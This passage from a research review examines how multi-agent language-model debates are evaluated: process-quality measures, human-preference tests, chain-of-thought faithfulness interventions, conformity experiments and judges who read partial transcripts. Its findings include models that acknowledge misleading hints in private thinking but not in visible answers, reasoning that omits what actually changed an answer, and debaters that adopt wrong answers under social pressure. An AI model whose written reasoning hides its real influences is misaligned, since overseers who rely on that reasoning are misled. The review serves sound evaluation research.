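| One debater dominates | 26% | 34% | **83%** | 29% |
| Debaters agree too early | 33% | 27% | 24% | **76%** |
| Debaters agree without evidence | 64% | 31% | 42% | 38% |
| Debaters switch back and forth | 58% | 52% | 11% | 55% |

Each of the first four faults mainly lowered the measure designed for it. But Pitre and colleagues confirmed the faults by inspecting how the debaters' answers changed, and the measures use the same information. The test therefore shows that the measures can detect obvious faults, which is easier than detecting subtler ones that arise without instructions.

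Agreement without evidence lowered responsiveness less than it lowered any other measure. This makes sense, because a debater that copies the others also moves towards their positions. Engagement fell further, possibly because the rubric scorer gave unsupported agreement a low reasoning score.

### Comparison with human readers

For the main test, Pitre and colleagues used two kinds of debate on questions with no correct answer. In one, debaters based on interviews with people in Miami's public agencies, charities, businesses and universities discussed city planning. In the other, debaters played US senators such as Bernie Sanders and Tim Scott. Each debate lasted up to five rounds and used copies of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B or Gemini 1.5 Pro, or a mixture of these models.

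Annotators read 60 pairs of debates from each setting and chose the one with better deliberation. They did not know which models had taken part or how the debates had scored. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice became the standard. Their agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows how often each measure gave the higher score to the debate people preferred, with the range across the four groups of models:

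| Measure | City planning | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 49–53% | 48–52% |
| Whether debaters reached consensus | 53–57% | 51–55% |
| Rubric scorer's overall score | 58–63% | 56–60% |
| Stability | 59–64% | 60–64% |
| Welfare | 62–66% | 59–65% |
| Engagement | 61–68% | 63–67% |
| Balance | 66–73% | 64–71% |
| Responsiveness | 69–73% | 67–71% |
| Equality of influence | 70–76% | 65–70% |
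| Average of the four process measures | 72–75% | 70–74% |

The average of the four measures beat the rubric scorer in all eight comparisons, by 11 to 14 percentage points. If each comparison used all 60 pairs, the gap is about seven or eight pairs. The consistency is more convincing than any single result, which could easily be luck. Consensus was only slightly better than chance, which is good evidence against using it as a proxy for quality.

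However, the instructions told the annotators to consider engagement, responsiveness, fairness of influence and coherence, which are nearly the same properties that the measures encode. The result therefore shows that the formulas capture much of what people notice when told to look for these properties, but not that people would choose the same properties themselves. A stronger test would ask a separate group which debate they would rather rely on, without giving them a list.

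The comparison with the rubric scorer is also fair only if the scorer received the same list. The process measures depend on a model's reasoning scores, so their advantage comes from combining those scores with the record of which agents moved to which positions. Repeating the comparison with every reasoning score set to 1 would show how much the movements contribute by themselves.

### Debates with a correct answer

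Pitre and colleagues also ran debates on 100 MMLU-Pro questions. They gave the debaters complementary roles, such as sceptic, verifier and evidence reader, and some evidence readers could look up outside information.

The average of the process measures correlated with whether the final answer was right at 0.52 to 0.57, compared with 0.35 to 0.39 for the rubric scorer's overall score and 0.17 to 0.20 for consensus. When the first majority was wrong, debates with high process scores ended with the right answer 74% of the time, and those with low scores 40%.

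Pitre and colleagues take this as a sign that good deliberation matters most when a group has to correct itself. But as in the puzzles of Wu and colleagues, a group with a wrong majority usually has to switch answers to recover. Those switches count towards engagement, so some of the 34-point gap would appear whatever the quality of the arguments. A useful fact from an evidence reader could also cause both the switches and the right answer. The rubric scorer may also be able to answer some questions itself and give better reasoning scores to debaters that choose the right answer. Comparing only debates with the same number of switches would remove only the problem of counting switches as engagement.

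### Good debates that score badly

A debater that is right from the start and holds its position gets no credit for engagement, however well it answers objections. In the coat debate, A would score zero even though its correct calculation persuaded C. This matters most when the other debaters are wrong, because the group then needs the correct debater to hold its position.

Responsiveness has a related problem, because conformity also moves a debater towards the group. By the multiple-choice formula, B and C were not responsive when they switched to the correct answer, $66. Each saw one other debater with $66 and one with $68, so the correct answer had no more supporters than the wrong one. If A had conformed by switching to $68, that would have counted as responsive.

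The formulas also have trouble with an example that Pitre and colleagues use to explain them. Three debaters first answer 20, 40 and 50, and the correct answer is 40. In a bad version of the debate, the second debater copies the first, then the third does too, and all end with 20. In a good version, the third gives reasons for joining the second at 40, while the first listens but keeps 20. These are the scores if every message has a reasoning score of 1:

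| Measure | Debaters copy 20 | Debaters reason about 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Changes that count as responsive | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Influence asymmetry (lower is better) | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Balance | 0.42 | 0 |

The bad debate scores better than the good one on every measure except responsiveness, where the two tie. Giving copying a low reasoning score could reverse the result for engagement, but not for asymmetry or balance. The good debate looks completely dominated by one debater because its only change was towards that debater, and its balance is zero because all the convergence happened at once. Longer debates with more changes would give less extreme scores, but this weakness means the four measures can't be used to certify a single short debate.

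Balance also fails when positions don't change. If the standard deviation stays at 1.6 for three rounds, $C_{\max}$ is zero and the formula gives the full mark of 1, whereas a debate that steadily reaches agreement over five rounds can get no more than 0.75. Yet balance fell by 22% when Pitre and colleagues told debaters not to change position, so either some of them changed anyway or the code treats unchanging debates differently from the printed formula.

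Quick agreement isn't always a fault either. Bilgin and colleagues stop a debate once the entropy of its answers is low enough. In tests with seven debaters on MMLU-Pro, this rule was more accurate for three small models than waiting for a simple majority or unanimity, and it generally used fewer tokens than the majority rule.

In reply to some of these concerns, Pitre and colleagues say that each measure detects a particular fault and that readers should consider the measures together. This works for the frozen debate, where the engagement score of zero reveals the problem. It helps less with the copying example, where no measure gives the better debate a better score. The comparison with human readers also averaged the measures into one score, which conflicts with reading them separately.

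They also found that accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose as the measures went from low to moderate values, then levelled off or fell. They conclude that too much updating can be as harmful as too little. This reasonably supports using a very low score as a warning sign that prompts someone to read the transcript, but it is also a reason not to train or select debaters for the highest possible scores.

### Debaters that change their reasons but not their position

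These measures may have little to detect in debates between newer models. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) ran debates on 50 opinion questions with GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. In 92.2% to 96.6% of cases, a debater's final choice was the same as its first.

What the debaters said about each other's messages varied much more. They reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies when told to seek common ground, but in only 9.5% to 19.3% when told to test each position and not agree without a substantive reason. A score based on how much debaters seem to disagree would therefore depend heavily on the prompt, while engagement would be close to zero in most of these debates.

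A debater can respond to an argument without changing its choice. In one debate, GPT-5.6 Terra and Inkling both rejected the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. Terra challenged two of Inkling's reasons, including that university is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both corrections and rewrote its position but kept its choice. Such an exchange could be an example of good deliberation, yet it would receive no credit for engagement or responsiveness.

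Qian detected smaller changes by asking some debaters to rate their own earlier statements. After a peer disagreed with Qwen, its most likely rating fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases. Inkling's rating rarely changed. Unlike Pitre and colleagues' debaters, these had no assigned political or professional identities, so the results aren't directly comparable. But a measure for current models probably needs to track reasons as well as positions.

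### What people reward when they rate debates

Human preference also depends on what people are asked. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, asked people which speaker's arguments were more persuasive. They collected 192 debates about government intervention in Britain among 13 students and nine language-model set-ups. Seven people judged each of 1,386 pairs of excerpts, giving 9,702 judgements.

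Readers found all nine models more persuasive than every student. But when the researchers ranked the debaters by who won under formal rules, a student came first, and students took five of the top ten places. The two rankings put 38% of all possible pairs of debaters in opposite order. The system that readers found most persuasive, a version of GPT-4o that could look up arguments, came thirteenth under the formal rules.

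Robinson and colleagues conclude that persuasive writing and logical strength do not always go together. But the formal ranking is a weak measure of logic. A debater lost when it conceded its opponent's main claim or withdrew its own, and each model judged for itself whether it had done so. A debater that refused to concede could therefore rank above one that accepted a good objection. Rulings from an independent judge would be better evidence for the conclusion.

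Individual readers also disagreed a great deal, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.188, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Yet left-leaning and right-leaning readers, men and women, and most age groups produced similar overall rankings. Combining many noisy judgements can therefore produce a stable ranking. That stability doesn't show what the ranking measures, since readers could all be responding to the same polished style.

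Narrower questions seem to produce more agreement. The medical raters who agreed so closely for Wang and Yang were told to judge only whether two explanations matched and to ignore correctness, writing quality and format. In Qian's study, a model labelled how far one reply agreed with another, and a person who checked 50 of the labels accepted 43.

Some studies have people rate what a debate produces:

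- *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* had three people compare 120 pieces of creative writing in pairs. They agreed with one another 79% of the time, and a model agreed with their majority choice 81% of the time, far above the 56% to 63% for debate transcripts. The criteria and models differed, but following who influenced whom across several messages may simply be harder than comparing two finished texts.
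- In *R-Debater* (2025), 20 members of a university debating society chose among statements from four systems. They chose the system under study 76.3% of the time. The published percentages fit a total of only 38 choices, so this is a small test.
- Havranek and Irsova, in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, had the authors of 44 economics papers rank three AI reports on their own work. They preferred a report written in a single pass to reports from two debate systems, although one of those systems used about thirty times as many tokens.

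Havranek and Irsova also found that authors who remembered the real referee report from their journal usually ranked it first and never last, while three AI judges almost always ranked it last. An author knows which comments would improve the paper, so the author's preference is more informative here than a general reader's would be. However, it measures the usefulness of the report rather than the quality of the debate behind it.

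Annotators can also diagnose what went wrong in a debate instead of choosing the better of two. In *Stay Focused* (2025), they were instructed to label why a debate had drifted off its task. The options include lack of progress, logical errors, gaps in knowledge and poor feedback, which covers both excessive criticism and excessive agreement. Labelling takes about ten minutes per debate but, unlike a preference between two debates, it identifies a fault that a developer could try to fix.

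### Good conduct without shared understanding

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, looks for "meta-consensus", a shared understanding of how reasons relate to policies, which is possible even when people want different policies. Flechtner argues that good conduct and human approval are not enough, because a group can discuss an issue politely and produce a statement that everyone likes without its members understanding how the others reached their views.

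The Deliberative Reason Index measures this with a survey before and after the debate. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank several policies. For each pair of participants $i$ and $j$, researchers calculate how similar their ratings of the considerations are, $\rho(C_i,C_j)$, and how similar their policy rankings are, $\rho(P_i,P_j)$. With $n_p$ pairs,

$$\text{DRI}=1-\frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{(i,j)}\left|\rho(C_i,C_j)-\rho(P_i,P_j)\right|.$$

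If two people have a correlation of 0.6 on considerations but 0.2 on policies, the index for that pair is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. It would be 1 if both correlations were 0.6 or both were −0.6, so agreement between the two people does not in itself raise the index.

Flechtner used data from groups of five language models that discussed 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. On an automated version of the Discourse Quality Index, the models averaged 2.94 out of 4, compared with 2.98 for people in a European deliberative poll. But when the models had detailed instructions on how to deliberate, their Deliberative Reason Index rose by only about 0.03, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies. The confidence interval for the models' gain included zero.

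The models also began closer to agreement, with an average distance of 6.5 between their survey responses, compared with 18.8 in the human groups. During discussion, the distance rose slightly to 6.8 for the models and fell to 17.6 for the people. Flechtner tried to increase the models' initial disagreement in 60 debates on three topics by giving them personas based on real participants' views. Their starting distance rose to 27.7, above the human level, but the index did not improve.

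## Interventions that test whether the written reasoning drove the answer

A score for a debater's reasoning is informative about its answer only if the reasoning influenced that answer. We can't tell whether it did from the wording alone. C's correct calculation in the coat debate, for example, would score well even if C had settled on $66 before writing it. Researchers therefore intervene by changing what the model has read or written, or by cutting its reasoning short, and check what happens to the answer.

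### Tests on single models

In an early test, Turpin and colleagues (2023) put misleading cues in prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority figure. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), the cues swayed the models' answers, but the written explanations never mentioned them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, another early test, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning chain short, added mistakes to it or replaced it with filler. How much the answer depended on the chain varied considerably between tasks.

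Reasoning models write out their thinking before giving a visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 such models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking but not in its visible answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. A debate transcript that contains only visible answers would therefore omit many influences that the models acknowledged in their thinking.

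However, checking for a mention of the hint is an imperfect test of faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model may also mention a hint while checking its answer, even if the hint didn't affect that answer.

Altering the chain avoids this problem. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model then reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. On the mathematics, it nearly always ignored the corrupted step. On harder tasks, it sometimes reached the right answer by noticing the error and correcting it, so a right answer doesn't always mean that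 the model ignored the chain. Jia and Mu note that the test shows whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it describes the model's internal computation.

Question difficulty matters for much larger models too. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) stopped DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B partway through their reasoning and forced them to answer. They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from a model's internal activity. On general-knowledge questions, both methods often revealed the final answer near the start, well before another model could infer it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer emerged gradually, at about the rate the text revealed it. The contrast between the two kinds of question was weaker for GPT-OSS.

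Even when a model needs its reasoning, it may not need all of it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that the answer often settles in a single step, on average around the middle of the chain. On competition mathematics, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in only 61% of runs when a fifth of the numbers up to that step were altered, compared with 95% when the altered numbers came after it. Altering the later numbers left the steps that settled the answer intact, so the 95% result shows that the later steps were redundant in those runs, but not that they could never have caught a mistake. The study also excluded questions that the models could answer correctly without reasoning, on which the whole chain may be unnecessary.

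### Forcing an answer before a debater writes

In a debate, the other debaters' messages can determine a debater's answer before its own reasoning starts. Batra and colleagues built the MAD Bench benchmark to study this influence. Its 2,400 questions cover knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and safety (for example, whether to comply with a harmful request). Of these, 1,700 have reference answers. The other 700, such as whether a school should group pupils by ability, have none, so a changed answer shows that the debater was influenced but not whether its answer improved.

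Batra and colleagues had three copies of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B answer each question and then debate for three rounds. They also ran a control of the same length in which the copies reflected independently.

The forced-answer test works as follows:

1. Find a response in which a debater changed its answer.
2. Return to the moment when the debater had read the round's messages but had not yet written anything.
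3. Add the words that introduce a final answer, and see which option the model ranks as most likely.
4. Count the change as already settled if this option matches the answer the debater went on to write.

The test needs a fixed list of options, so it leaves out questions with numerical answers.

| Model | Changes already settled in debate | Changes already settled in reflection | Mean difference on questions with changes in both |
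|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% | 40.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% | 15.6 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% | 35.9 points |

For roughly half to two-thirds of the changes in debate, reading the messages was enough to make the model favour the new answer before it started writing. The lower rates in reflection make sense, because a model that has read nothing new has little reason to favour a different answer at that point. These lower rates also show that the forced-answer prompt alone doesn't cause most of the early switches.

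Writing seems to reverse few of these early shifts, since debaters that kept their answers had forced answers that already matched their written ones 97% to 99% of the time. Contested topics may be an exception. On public policy and moral trade-offs, Qwen's forced answers changed 15 to 20 percentage points more often than its written answers.

Batra and colleagues ran two controls on Qwen, each of which put different text where the debater's own reasoning would have gone:

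| Text before the forced answer | Settled in debate | Settled in reflection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 22.3% | 43.1 points |
| A neutral sentence, repeated | 62.9% | 15.6% | 47.3 points |
| Qwen's reasoning about another question | 52.6% | 48.0% | 4.6 points |

The neutral sentence made little difference, so the result doesn't depend on how much text comes before the answer. In the last row, the gap closed mainly because the reflection rate more than doubled, while the debate rate fell by only 13 points. Batra and colleagues nevertheless conclude from that row that unrelated reasoning destroys the effect.

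Distraction could explain the increase. The test includes only responses that ended with a new answer, and many MAD Bench questions have just two options. On those questions, anything that makes the model abandon its previous answer produces a match. Reasoning about an unrelated question might do this, in which case the match would not show when the model made its decision.

Forced answers also show only which option is ahead, not by how much, so an option with a probability of 51% counts the same as one with 99%. Even after a debater had written all its reasoning, the forced answer matched the written one for only 94.1% of Qwen's changes in debate and 86.8% of Llama's. In the smaller DeepSeek models that Boppana and colleagues tested, forced answers were less accurate than probes, possibly because the prompt interrupts the model unnaturally. A forced answer could therefore miss a decision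 that the model has already made.

An agent that decides before it writes can still explain its decision accurately. C may have found A's point about the tax convincing while reading, then written down that same point. To test this, a researcher has to change what C reads.

### Which parts of a message change the answer

Batra and colleagues edited the other debaters' messages to leave only the final answer or only the reasoning. They measured the effect with an adoption margin. If a debater previously answered $X$ and another debater answered $Y$, the margin is

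$$m=\log p(Y)-\log p(X),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives each option. For Qwen, the answer alone raised the margin by 0.59, the reasoning alone by 1.31 and the full message by 1.95. In other words, they multiplied the odds of $Y$ against $X$ by about 1.8, 3.7 and 7. The reasoning's share of the two separate effects was 1.31/(0.59 + 1.31), or 69%. For Gemma it was 60%.

These shares may overstate the influence of the reasons. The reasoning-only version omitted the line with the final answer, but reasoning often reveals its conclusion. If A's message still contained "$60 + $6 = $66", C would still have A's answer.

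Reasoning can also be influential when it is wrong. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave models a question, a correct answer presented as their own earlier one, and a message from another debater with a wrong answer. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer:

| Contents of the message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
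| Wrong answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Wrong answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Wrong answer and generic text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Wrong answer and plausible but false reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Plausible false reasoning was the most persuasive message for all three models. Generic text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer but DeepSeek less likely. Hao and colleagues chose cases where GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary debates. The messages with reasoning were also longer, which may explain part of their effect.

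Reasons mattered less in Shu's program-checking debates, where all seven models changed their verdicts at least as often after seeing random verdicts as after seeing real ones.

The apparent author of a message also affects its influence. When Batra and colleagues relabelled another debater's response as the receiving debater's own, the margin moved towards that response by 0.75 for Qwen, 1.09 for Llama and 1.30 for Gemma. For Qwen, this effect was larger than that of another debater's bare answer. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt changed the margin by at most about 0.03. Qian found a similar bias towards earlier answers. Once Qwen3.8-27B had stated an opinion, the average probability of that option rose from 45.9% to 93.0%.

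Batra and colleagues also varied the description of the other debater. Changing its record on similar questions from poor to strong moved the margin by 0.56 for Qwen, 0.88 for Llama and 1.91 for Gemma. Describing it as a professor instead of an ordinary member of the public moved the margin by 0.08, 0.01 and 0.79, respectively. In all three models, a debater described as a professor with a poor record had less influence than one with no description.

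A debater can reasonably give more weight to a source with a good record. But if it changes its answer partly for that reason and then defends the new answer only with a calculation, its written reasoning omits part of the cause. Reasoning in writing also doesn't necessarily correct a bad way of weighing sources. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), four models, including Sonnet and Opus, barely distinguished sources with impossible statistics from sources with valid ones, whether or not they reasoned in writing first.

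### Answers that change without a debate

Some changes need no message at all. In their main experiment, Hao and colleagues had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. They then took 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, which gave 5,200 individual answers. Starting from the same answer each time, every copy answered again under three separate conditions:

| What the model saw | Answers that changed |
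|---|---|
| Nothing from the other debaters | 37.0% |
| The others' answers | 46.9% |
| The others' answers and reasoning | 50.6% |

Hao and colleagues isolated the influence of other debaters by looking at the 3,277 cases in which the model kept its answer when it reflected alone. In 960 of these (29.3%), the model adopted another debater's answer after seeing only the answers, which they call strict conformity. In another 487, it did so only when it also saw the reasoning.

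| | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed after seeing answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Changed only after seeing reasoning | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Among the answers that changed only after the model saw the reasoning, new errors slightly outnumbered corrections, so an argument's success in changing an answer is poor evidence that it is good.

Wrong answers survived reflection partly because the model had no correct answer to adopt. In 49.2% of these cases, no other debater in the group was right. GPT-4o showed some ability to choose well when another debater was right. Hao and colleagues found that when it could see the reasoning, it adopted a correction 40.4% of the time and a new error 32.1% of the time, after adjusting for how many others shared its starting answer.

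The rate of spontaneous change depends heavily on the prompt. In a separate test on graduate-level science questions, 8.8% of GPT-4o's answers changed when the prompt asked it to answer again, and 16.7% changed when the prompt asked it to reconsider. A control should therefore use the same wording as the debate it is compared with.

The rate of spontaneous changes also depends on the model. On MMLU-Pro questions where its copies disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers without seeing the others, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% when it saw the others' answers. Subtracting its control rate of 74.1% from this would give a negative estimate of influence, even though the other answers may have influenced the model by making it more stable. Looking only at answers that survive reflection avoids this subtraction, but some answers that survive one control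 run would change in another, so strict conformity probably still includes some spontaneous changes.

Reading the others' reasoning did not improve the group's accuracy. The majority vote was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions both after reflection and after debate with full reasoning. Compared with reflection, debate corrected 107 majority votes and turned another 107 from right to wrong, while using 57% more tokens.

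### Disagreement that leaves answers unchanged

Answers were much more stable in Qian's debates on opinion questions, where debaters switched options in 4.1% to 5.2% of turns. To test whether stronger opposition would change more answers, Qian returned to 300 points in debates between different companies' models and privately instructed one debater to oppose the message it was answering. The other debater then disagreed in 76.0% of its replies, up from 25.7% in the original debates, but changed its chosen option in only 7.7% of cases, up from 6.4%.

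The opposing reply had more effect on how strongly Qwen3.8-27B endorsed its earlier statement. Qian had the model rate that statement from 1 to 7 after reading either the opposing reply or neutral filler of similar length. Its average rating was 6.76 after the filler and 5.54 after the opposing reply. Inkling's averages were 6.99 and 6.79. Since only the incoming message differed, the comparison separates the effect of the argument from the effect of asking again. Qian ran no such control for changes of option, so some of those changes may have been spontaneous.

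Debaters rarely conceded openly. When a debater strongly agreed with a reply that had opposed its position, it switched options every time in debates between GPT-5.6 models and 55% of the time in debates between different companies' models. Each group had 20 cases or fewer.

Neither Qian's 4% to 5% nor the 37% that Hao and colleagues found is a general rate for debates, and several differences between the studies may explain the gap. Hao and colleagues kept only questions on which copies of GPT-4o disagreed, so the model was probably unsure of many answers. Qian used newer models and opinion questions, and had debaters state their choice along with their reply.

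### Agreement with less independent support

When messages settle answers early, agreement can spread faster than accuracy improves. Batra and colleagues compared the vote after three rounds of debate with the opening vote, and counted how often all three debaters agreed on a wrong answer:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy compared with the opening vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
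| Unanimous wrong answers compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |

Llama's gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Its rate of unanimous wrong answers was 19.2% after debate and 11.8% after reflection.

Most of the new agreement formed around the opening majority. Groups that began with a two-to-one split and became unanimous settled on the majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. When the opening majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups unanimously settled on its answer in 76% of debates. With reflection alone, this happened 54% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Llama.

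Batra and colleagues also ran twelve-round debates on 600 of the questions. On those where the debaters had disagreed at first, their errors were so correlated after debate that three debaters were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection. A sound argument that persuaded everyone would also lower this number, but the rise in unanimous errors makes the loss of independence a concern.

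### Separate scores for arguments and faithfulness

An argument can support an answer well without accurately describing why the agent chose that answer, and the reverse is also possible. In the coat debate, B's bare agreement with $66 may be a fairly faithful account of why B switched, but it gives no support for the answer. C's calculation supports the answer well but may not describe why C switched. Averaging quality and faithfulness into one score would hide this difference.

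A rubric scorer can grade C's argument as it stands, but measuring its faithfulness takes further runs. A researcher could repeat round two many times, sometimes removing A's explanation and leaving only its answer. If C still switched to $66 just as often, the switch didn't depend on the explanation C later gave as its reason. Reflection runs would show how often C switches without reading anything. The researcher could also corrupt a step in C's own calculation, as Jia and Mu do, and check whether the error carries through to C's answer.

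Which score matters more depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know whether $66 is correct can check C's calculation without knowing when C settled on that answer. A developer who wants to predict how C will respond to a confident but mistaken debater needs to know what changed C's answer. The quality of an argument can also matter when the argument had no effect on its author's answer, because the other debaters may read it in the next round.

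Batra and colleagues tested only models with 8 to 10 billion parameters, in groups of identical copies, so their percentages may not hold for stronger or more varied debaters. Boppana and colleagues could predict the answers of larger DeepSeek models earlier on general-knowledge questions, which suggests that strong debaters may settle easy questions even sooner. On hard questions, where DeepSeek-R1's answer emerged as it reasoned, a debater's written reasoning may influence its answer more than the small-model results suggest.

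## What judges and readers miss in partial transcripts and summaries

The people and models that evaluate a debate rarely read everything the debaters wrote. An evaluator may see only the opening statements or a summary of the exchange, and debaters may keep part of their reasoning private. The assessment of a debate can therefore depend on which text the evaluator reads.

### How much of the transcript a judge uses

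In early experiments, judges depended on the transcript for evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models debated questions about a story that the judge could not read. Judge models chose the right answer 76% of the time with debate and 48% of the time in a simple baseline without it. Debate helped partly because the debaters could quote the story. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too.

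In the researchers' own experiments, the judge saw the whole problem. A proposer solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. The judge, a weaker model, then decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the researchers also ran a version called consultancy, in which the proposer argued without a critic.

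They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. If 70% of the solutions are right, a judge that approves all of them is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 41%. With the main prompts, debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over consultancy for three of the five pairings of debaters and judge. It made no measurable difference for the other two. A simpler judge prompt halved the gain for one of the three, to 7.3 points.

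Elasky and colleagues then removed the rebuttals, leaving the judge with the proposer's solution and the critic's opening position. For the three pairings that benefited from debate, the judge gave the same verdict as it had with rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases, and macro-F1 did not measurably change. They conclude that an answer, a single independent critique and a judge give nearly all the benefit of debate with less compute. They limit this conclusion to labelling answers, since rebuttals might still help train debaters.

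If rebuttals almost never change the verdict, verdict accuracy is a very poor measure of how well debaters answer each other. A debater that evaded an objection would probably get the same result as one that answered it. The 1% to 6% of verdicts that differed may overstate the effect of rebuttals, because a judge can also give different verdicts on the same text.

The researchers also reviewed the judges' written explanations to see whether they had checked the solution themselves. This table shows how often they did so when their verdict was correct:

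| Debaters / judge | Solution only | Solution and proposer's defence | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

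Debate helped the first three pairings. In the last two, the judge checked less once a critic had spoken and tended to summarize the critic's view. Elasky and colleagues conclude that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to verify.

Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show how much verification matters by itself. The critics in those pairings were no better than a judge that read only the solution, and even a careful judge would have gained little from them. Pairing a good critic with a passive judge would separate the two explanations.

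The last two rows also show that both judges checked the solution about twice as often when they saw the full debate, including rebuttals, as when they saw only the openings. Their verdicts didn't improve, so this effect isn't visible from the verdicts alone.

### When a longer transcript makes scoring worse

Extra rounds did no harm in those tasks, but they hurt essay scoring. In *MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an Advocate describes an essay's strengths on one trait, such as organization, and a Skeptic replies with its weaknesses. A judge reads the exchange along with essays that people have already marked, then gives a mark. The essays are the same stories about patience and laughter that Keramati, Cheok and colleagues used to test their rubric.

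The researchers measured agreement with human graders by quadratic weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large differences most. They varied who spoke first, whether the judge read one exchange or two parallel ones, and how many rounds each lasted. Averaging their results over the traits gives these figures:

| What the judge reads | Patience stories | Laughter stories |
|---|---|---|
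| Advocate first, one round | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Advocate first, two rounds | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Both exchanges, one round | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Both exchanges, two rounds | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Skeptic first, one round | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Skeptic first, two rounds | 0.02 | 0.16 |

(The paper's key calls the single exchanges "Advocate-only" and "Skeptic-only". But the first row nearly matches the results for the full method with GPT-4o-mini, in which the Skeptic replies, so the labels probably refer to the first speaker.)

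A second round roughly halved agreement on the patience stories when the Advocate spoke first, and reduced it even more when the judge read both exchanges. Keramati and colleagues suggest that longer debates become wordy, drift off the point and contradict themselves. They ran each configuration only once, so the small differences mean little, but the largest are hard to attribute to chance.

Kappa falls if a judge ranks the essays correctly but marks them all too low, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the judge missed relevant evidence. Reading mostly criticism would probably lower the marks. Of the 173 incorrect marks from the full method that the researchers examined, 146 were too low. In about a third of the errors, the judge had adopted the debate's framing, and in another 18% it had accepted a debater's false claim. Measuring how well the judge ranked the essays would show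 whether a second round makes the judge miss evidence or only lowers its marks.

The transcript also added little in some cases. A judge that had the marked examples but no debate averaged 0.45 on the patience stories, the same as with one round of debate. On the laughter stories, it averaged 0.50 without debate and 0.57 with it.

The task may explain why extra rounds did harm here but not in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. If a critic claims that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can work through that input. The judge has no comparable test for whether an essay's organization deserves a 4 or a 5, so may give more weight to whichever side argues more.

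### Reasoning that debaters keep private

Even a complete transcript may contain only the debaters' public arguments. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, two debaters argue about whether another model's response contains an error. Each turn has a private part for thinking and a public argument, and the judge reads only the argument.

The instructions assign much of the evaluation to the private part. There, a debater should:

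1. choose two to four checks that would settle the question;
2. apply each check to both sides, and plan a revision if its own side fails;
3. find quotations from the task's requirements;
4. identify the opponent's strongest correct point;
5. note any change in its own view.

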